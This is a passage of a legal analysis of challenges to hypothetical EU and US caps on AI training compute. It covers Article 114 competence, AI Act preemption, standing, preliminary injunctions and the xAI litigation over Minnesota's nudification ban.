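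The leading case is *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), usually called the first Tobacco Advertising case. A Union directive had banned nearly all advertising and sponsorship by tobacco companies. The Court struck down the entire directive because Article 114, then numbered differently, is not a general power to regulate the market. A law based on that article must remove real obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition. Different national rules on advertising could stop a magazine from crossing a border, but a ban on posters, ashtrays and cinema advertisements did not help trade. The directive also did not guarantee that products complying with it could circulate freely.

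Challengers could similarly argue that a training run is not a product crossing a border and that the real purpose of a training cap is safety. They could add that there are no conflicting laws to harmonize, since no member state appears to have its own compute limit.

The last point is the weakest, because the Court has said repeatedly that safety or public health may be a decisive reason for an internal-market law, as long as the law also serves the market. The Court also accepts laws that prevent future obstacles to trade, if those obstacles are likely to appear. The Union would therefore need evidence that member states were likely to adopt different training limits. Draft laws in two or three countries would be much stronger evidence than general public concern about AI.

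The Union cannot justify a training cap as a way to prevent conflicting national caps if the AI Act already forbids member states to adopt them. The threat to the market from conflicting caps is more believable if the Act leaves member states free to adopt them, so the Union's lawyers would have an interest in reading the Act narrowly.

Legislators could avoid part of the difficulty by presenting the cap as an amendment to the AI Act. In *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019), the Court of Justice upheld tighter EU rules on semi-automatic firearms, reasoning that once the Union has harmonized a subject, it may adapt its rules to new dangers and new knowledge without proving each time that another obstacle to trade has appeared. That reasoning would help the case for a cap considerably, but challengers would object that the AI Act harmonized the sale and use of AI and left training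 largely unregulated.

Two older judgments show that Article 114 can support limits on how companies make things. In *Titanium Dioxide* (1991), the Court approved its use for rules on industrial waste, because production costs varied with each country's rules. In the first *Tobacco Advertising* case, the Court distinguished those cost differences from the remote advantage that advertising agencies had in countries with lenient rules. A cap in one member state would handicap the developers who trained there, as strict waste rules handicapped factories.

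In *British American Tobacco* (2002), the Court of Justice upheld maximum levels of tar and nicotine for cigarettes made in the Union, including those meant only for export. It allowed the limits on production for export because the cigarettes might return illegally and undermine the limits on sales within the Union.

The EU example cap restricts production but does not ban offering models trained above the limit. Adding that ban would bring the law much closer to *British American Tobacco* and make it more consistent under the Charter. Drafters should also include a clause that forbids member states from blocking a model because of its training compute if it complies with the EU limit. Without these additions, the Union might well win, but the result would be far less certain than under Article 16.

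The Union must also respect subsidiarity, which means that it should act only if member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. The AI Act addresses this in a single recital, one of the numbered paragraphs in a law's preamble. According to the European Commission's *Recital 176* page, the Union can better achieve the Act's aim because of the scale and effects of the action. The argument is even easier to make for a cap, since a developer could avoid a limit in one member state by renting chips in another.

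If Article 114 failed as a legal basis, the Union could try Article 352 TFEU, which fills gaps in its powers. That would require the Parliament's consent and the agreement of every national government, so one country hoping to attract AI companies could block the cap.

### A cap in a single member state

A member state might pass its own cap rather than wait for the Union to act. The AI Act could block that cap, because EU law overrides conflicting national law. Whether it does is a question similar to preemption in the United States, and the Act's text supports arguments on both sides.

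According to the AI Act's first recital, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Act prevents member states from restricting the "development, marketing and use" of AI systems unless it explicitly authorizes them to. No provision explicitly authorizes a limit on training, so the Act seems to bar member states from imposing a cap.

A recital helps judges interpret a law, but it is not binding and cannot override the articles. The European Commission's *Article 1* page shows that the binding text lays down harmonized rules for placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. That list does not include development, and Article 2(8) excludes development before release from the Act. A government could argue that the Union cannot have harmonized an activity that its own law does not cover.

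Developers would answer that the exclusion was meant to leave research free rather than let national governments restrict it. Another recital, which artificialintelligenceact.eu also reproduces, states that the Act should respect freedom of science and should not undermine research and development. Article 2(8) requires developers to follow applicable Union law and does not mention national law.

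Neither reading is clearly right, because the binding text better supports the government's and the Act's purpose better supports the developers'. A court that wanted to protect the single market would probably side with the developers, particularly if the national limit indirectly banned the sale of large models.

A national law modeled on version (b) would be much less likely to be upheld. If Austria banned the sale of models trained above 10^27 FLOP, it would close its market to products that the AI Act allows companies to sell throughout the Union. Under the Act, only the Commission supervises general-purpose models, so Austria could not justify the ban as enforcement of EU rules either.

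Article 114 lets a member state ask for permission to introduce stricter rules after the Union has harmonized a subject, but only if the government has new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment and the problem is specific to that country. Fear of an AI system that could cause harm anywhere in the world does not meet these conditions.

The government also could not rely on precaution alone. Italy banned a type of genetically modified maize that the Union had authorized. In *Fidenato* (2017), the Court held that a member state could take emergency measures against such a product only if it was evident that the product posed a serious risk. The precautionary principle did not let Italy relax that condition.

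Even if the AI Act allowed a national training cap, the cap would have to comply with EU rules on free movement. An Irish cap, for example, would restrict a French company's freedom to open a training center in Ireland or rent computing power there. Ireland would have to show that the cap served an important public interest, pursued it consistently and went no further than necessary. The cap would also have to comply with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, because it would limit a freedom that EU law guarantees.

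The Court sometimes gives member states wide discretion under these rules. Vriesendorp (2025), in *INTERZERO (C-254/23)*, asks whether waste management has become "the new gambling". The Court has long let governments restrict gambling heavily, and even create monopolies, if they do so consistently. But a single country could hardly claim that its cap consistently reduced the danger if a developer could move the same training run to another member state.

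A cap would be even harder to defend if it seemed designed to hurt foreign companies. In *Commission v Hungary* (2026), the Court ruled against a Hungarian fee on certain building materials, which Hungary could not justify. Producers had to pay 90 percent of the difference between the selling price and a lower reference price, and most of the affected producers belonged to companies from other member states. But a high threshold is not suspicious in itself. In *Vodafone Magyarország* (2020), the Court accepted a tax whose higher rates fell mainly on foreign-owned companies, because the tax depended on turnover and the largest companies in that market happened to be foreign.

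Member states must also notify the Commission of draft technical rules on products and online services, and then normally wait three months before adopting them. Since *CIA Security* (1996), national courts have had to refuse to apply a technical rule that the government failed to notify. A ban on offering large models would almost certainly count as a technical rule. A ban on training might not, but a careful government would notify it anyway.

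The AI Act leaves national security to the member states, so a government could restrict training in its own military laboratories without difficulty. But it could not exempt a general cap on private companies from EU law just by calling it a security measure. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court rejected that argument from governments defending laws that required phone and internet companies to store their customers' data.

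Member states can also regulate data centers. In 2022 the Netherlands stopped issuing permits for the largest new ones for nine months because of concerns about land and electricity. The AI Act does not deal with zoning or the power grid, so a government could limit new data centers because of their land or electricity use if it treated companies from other member states fairly.

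## Where a challenge would be heard and whether the cap would apply meanwhile

The federal example cap expires at the end of 2029, and a constitutional case can take three years to go through trial, appeal and the Supreme Court. A developer with a good claim therefore needs to know how soon it can sue and whether a judge will suspend the cap during the case.

### Who can sue before anyone enforces the cap

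A developer can challenge a cap in federal court without first violating it, but must have standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant causes and a court order could remedy. Under *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a plaintiff who sues before the law is enforced must intend to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the law arguably forbids, and must face a credible threat of enforcement.

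The company planning the 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP run would meet that test if it could show reserved chips and a written training plan. A company planning to stop at 9 × 10^26 would not, because the cap would allow its run. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, held that a plaintiff lacked standing for a similar reason in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), a challenge to Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), Christopher Kohls had labeled his fake video of Kamala Harris as a parody. The ban covered only videos that a reasonable person would believe, so it did not threaten him. A state legislator who had shared the video without a label had standing.

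A cloud provider that rents out chips could sue over lost business. It would have more trouble raising its customers' free-speech rights, although courts sometimes allow that. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), a beer seller successfully challenged a law that discriminated against her young male customers.

An ordinary user would have the hardest time bringing a challenge. Kohls also argued that the ban would discourage other people from sharing his videos, but he had no evidence, and users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times. Someone who wanted to use a larger model would have to prove that a particular developer would have trained it and offered it to the public. Version (b) of the state example cap would make this easier, because a customer could point to an existing model that the law had taken off the local market.

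Trade associations often sue on behalf of their members, but in *NetChoice v. Griffin*, a case about age checks, Arkansas has disputed their right to do so. TechNet, an industry group, has filed a brief in the Eighth Circuit defending that right. A careful association would add at least one developer as a plaintiff.

### Attacking the whole statute

A plaintiff who brings a facial challenge asks a court to strike down a law in all its applications, while one who brings an as-applied challenge asks only for protection in their own situation. A facial challenger normally has to show that no application of the law would be valid, but in free-speech cases they only have to show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones.

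*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws on social media moderation, made that showing harder in practice. The lower courts had concentrated on Facebook's news feed and YouTube's home page. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because nobody had properly examined how the laws affected other services, such as direct messages or payment apps. A court must first work out everything the law covers and then compare its lawful and unlawful applications.

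A facial First Amendment challenge to the federal example cap would therefore need evidence about large runs for weather forecasting, drug discovery and self-driving cars as well as language models. Many of those runs involve no expression, so the cap could constitutionally apply to them. An as-applied claim would avoid the need for most of that evidence but, if it succeeded, would exempt only the plaintiff's run. A claim that an agency lacked authority to set a limit would not require evidence about other kinds of runs either, because the limit would be unlawful for every run.

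### Which court hears which claim

| Claim | Usual court | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The federal cap violates free speech or exceeds Congress's power | Federal district court | An order against enforcement |
| The federal cap takes property | Court of Federal Claims | Money |
| A state cap violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law | Federal district court | An order against the official who enforces it |
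| A county or city moratorium takes property | Federal district court | Money |
| A state cap takes property | State court | Money |

*Knick* is the reason for the fourth row. Before that 2019 decision, an owner seeking compensation from a local government had to sue in state court first, and losing there often prevented a later federal suit. *Knick* removed that requirement but not the states' own immunity from suits for money in federal court, which most appeals courts still apply to takings claims.

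A developer that wanted both to block the federal cap and to collect compensation would have to file in the right order. In *United States v. Tohono O'odham Nation* (2011), the Supreme Court read the governing statute to bar the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a case while the plaintiff has another suit pending over substantially the same facts, even if that suit asks for a different remedy. Appeals courts have allowed a plaintiff to file the money claim first and the other suit afterwards. A developer that sued in district court first might have to wait years to seek compensation.

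Congress can also choose which court hears a challenge. The TikTok law sent all challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington and gave challengers 165 days to contest the statute. President Biden signed it in April 2024, and the Supreme Court issued its final ruling less than nine months later. A similar clause in a training cap would shorten the uncertainty for both sides.

### The four factors

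A preliminary injunction can suspend a law until the court decides the case. A judge considers whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, how that harm compares with the harm the order would do to others, and what the public interest requires. When the government is the defendant, the last two factors merge.

The federal example cap would probably survive on the merits if Congress had built a good record, so the developer would have a weak case on the first factor, likelihood of success. A plausible claim is not enough, as xAI found when it tried to block California's training-data law. In the Eighth Circuit, a plaintiff who wants to suspend a statute must show that it is likely to win, whereas a "fair chance" is enough in other cases.

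Judges do not usually treat lost money as irreparable harm, because a defendant can pay it back. But the federal government is immune from damages for passing a law that violates the First Amendment, so many courts would count a developer's losses as irreparable. The Supreme Court also said in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is irreparable harm. In the Eighth Circuit, a likely First Amendment violation may no longer be enough by itself to show that harm. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), that court reversed an injunction in *Maixner v. Eidsness* (2026) because the plaintiffs had not separately proved irreparable harm, even though their free-speech claim was likely to succeed.

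A developer's loss depends on the run it planned. The cluster of 100,000 chips described at the start performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so it would reach 10^27 FLOP after about 289 days and finish the whole 1.2 × 10^27 run after about 347. Because the developer could lawfully start at once, a judge might see no emergency for nine months. The developer would answer that engineers set the pace of learning according to the planned length of a run, so a run stopped early produces a worse model than one planned to be that short.

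If, as before, better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability each year, a lawful run would match the blocked one about three months later. At the same rate, a developer planning a run of 10^28 FLOP would have to wait about 3.3 years for a lawful run to match it, which is longer than a cap lasting from January 2027 to the end of 2029. That developer has a much stronger claim to irreparable harm, but it is also asking to build a system well beyond the level that Congress considered dangerous.

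The government would argue that a judge can let a developer train later but cannot undo a catastrophe. Deleting the weights would help only if nobody had stolen them and the model had not already done damage. A judge could let the run continue but require the developer to keep the weights sealed until judgment. That would address the danger of release, but not any danger that arises during training. Unless the developer had strong evidence that its run was safe, most judges would probably defer to Congress on this point and leave the cap in force.

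### Why the first ruling may matter most

A preliminary order can block a law for more than a year. A trial judge blocked Minnesota's law on generic drug prices in December 2023, and the case still had no final judgment when the Eighth Circuit upheld the order 18 months later, in June 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Upholds Pause on Minnesota Generic Drug Law*, 2025).

Eighteen months is half the duration of a cap that starts in January 2027. If a judge suspended the cap for that long, a developer could complete the 347-day run with months to spare, and the model would already exist if the government later won. If the judge refused, the developer might spend the whole period waiting. Once the cap expired, a court would probably dismiss as moot the request to block it, leaving only a claim for money. Courts might then never decide whether the cap was constitutional.

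Courts can move much faster when the government's explanation is weak. The Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in two steps, on February 27 and March 3, 2026, and a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. In the later *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge called the administration's record "slim" because its entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum. Congress should have its evidence ready before it passes a cap, because the government may have to defend the law within weeks.

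### Companies outside the case

Until 2025, a single trial judge could suspend a federal policy for everyone in the country. In *Trump v. CASA*, a birthright citizenship case, six Supreme Court justices held that such universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave the federal courts. An injunction may now go only as far as necessary to give complete relief to the plaintiffs who have standing.

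If one developer won an injunction against the federal example cap, it alone could train above 10^27 FLOP, and its rivals would have to obey the limit or sue. They would sue quickly, because each month of delay would lengthen the winner's lead. The government could win against some of them in other courts, which would leave the limit binding on only some companies until the Supreme Court intervened.

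*CASA* left class actions available, but they fit this industry poorly. The rules require a class so large that joining everyone would be impractical, but perhaps only a dozen companies can afford a training run large enough to be capped. Courts are also wary of very broad classes. In January 2026, the Eighth Circuit suspended an injunction in a suit brought on behalf of everyone who observes or protests against an immigration operation in Minnesota, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Eighth Circuit Suspends Injunction Related to Federal Immigration Enforcement in Minnesota* (2026).

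The Court also left open whether a judge may still set aside an agency's regulation for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. If judges can, a cap written by an agency would be easier to block nationwide than the same cap written by Congress.

### xAI v. Ellison

The most instructive recent case about timing concerns a Minnesota law on fake nude images. The law bars the owners of websites, apps and software from letting users alter a picture of an identifiable person to realistically show an intimate body part that wasn't visible in the original. The penalty is up to $500,000 per violation, whether or not the company knew about it. The governor signed the law on May 7, 2026, and it took effect on August 1.

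xAI, which makes the image generator Grok Imagine, sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on July 27. It argued that the ban restricts speech by content and has no exceptions for consent, art or parody. Two days later it asked for an emergency order. Judge Donovan Frank (2026), in *Order*, refused on July 31, because waiting nearly three months after the signing suggested that the harm was not immediate.

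On August 18, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudify ban. The department criticized the ban as broader than federal law but took no side on the injunction, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* (2026). It gave the example of an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which Minnesota might punish and federal law would not. Minnesota asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that any free-speech rights at stake belonged to Grok's users and that xAI could not assert them.

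On September 4, Frank denied the preliminary injunction without deciding whether the ban violated the First Amendment. He found that the balance of harms tipped "steeply in favor of the State" and again cited xAI's delay. He wrote that xAI would have acted sooner if it had really feared irreparable harm (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). xAI appealed the same day. Frank then refused to suspend the ban during the appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, 2026).

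The Eighth Circuit suspended Minnesota's nudification ban on October 2. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI had disputed the finding that it delayed. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges may have excused the delay or thought the ban was probably unconstitutional. No decision on the appeal itself appears to have been reported by early December.

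xAI's delay therefore did not defeat its challenge, but the ban applied to the company for two months. Grok had already changed in the state before Frank ruled (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*). Challengers to Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, which was due to start on the same day, moved faster. They filed three suits between May 19 and June 3, early enough for a judge to rule before August. xAI had also sued earlier over Colorado's AI Act, filing on April 9, almost twelve weeks before that law was due to start.

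In *Kohls*, the legislator with standing was denied an injunction because she had waited 16 months to sue. The Eighth Circuit added that the case could probably have moved toward a final decision during the year the plaintiffs spent appealing. A developer facing a cap should sue within days of the bill's signing, with its training plan already in writing, and keep the main case moving during any appeal.

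### The European route

Most developers could not sue the Union directly over the EU example cap. Under Article 263 TFEU, a member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court of Justice to annul a regulation without showing a personal stake. A private company would have to sue in the lower General Court and show that the legislative act concerns it directly and individually.

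Individual concern is very hard to prove. Under *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), a company must have a characteristic that distinguishes it from everyone else, as if the law had named it. Being one of three companies in Europe able to train above 10^27 FLOP would not be enough, because others could join them later. A treaty change later relaxed this test for some other acts, but the Court confirmed in *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013) that it still applies to legislation.

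Anyone who does qualify must sue within two months. Under the courts' rules, that period begins 14 days after publication in the Official Journal and is extended by 10 days for distance, so a challenge to a regulation published on March 1 would be due by May 25. In Minnesota, xAI was denied a temporary order because it had delayed for nearly three months. A similar delay in the EU courts could get the whole case dismissed.

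Most developers would have to start in a national court, for example by contesting a national authority's plan to enforce the cap. The Court of Justice held in *Foto-Frost* (1987) that a national judge cannot declare an EU law invalid. If the objection seems well founded, the judge must refer the question to the Court of Justice. Vodafone challenged the EU's limits on roaming prices this way in London. The EU adopted those limits in June 2007 and the Court upheld them in June 2010, so a similar case about a three-year cap might end just before the cap expired.

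A challenger can ask for interim measures. In a direct action, it must show that its case is plausible, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and that the balance of interests favors it. Financial loss rarely counts as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. A national judge may suspend enforcement of an EU regulation only if the judge has serious doubts about its validity, refers the question to the Court if it is not already considering it, and gives proper weight to the Union's interest.

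A company can show irreparable harm and still fail to get a rule suspended. Amazon challenged an EU rule requiring it to publish a database of the advertisements on its store. In March 2024, the Court's vice-president accepted that Amazon had a plausible argument and would probably suffer serious, irreparable harm. He still ended a suspension Amazon had won earlier, because it could delay the law's protection of the public for years.

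Pfizer had the same trouble when it challenged the ban on its antibiotic for animal feed. In 1999, the president of the Union's lower court refused to suspend the ban, putting public health ahead of the company's losses. The court did not decide the case until 2002, and the ban applied throughout.
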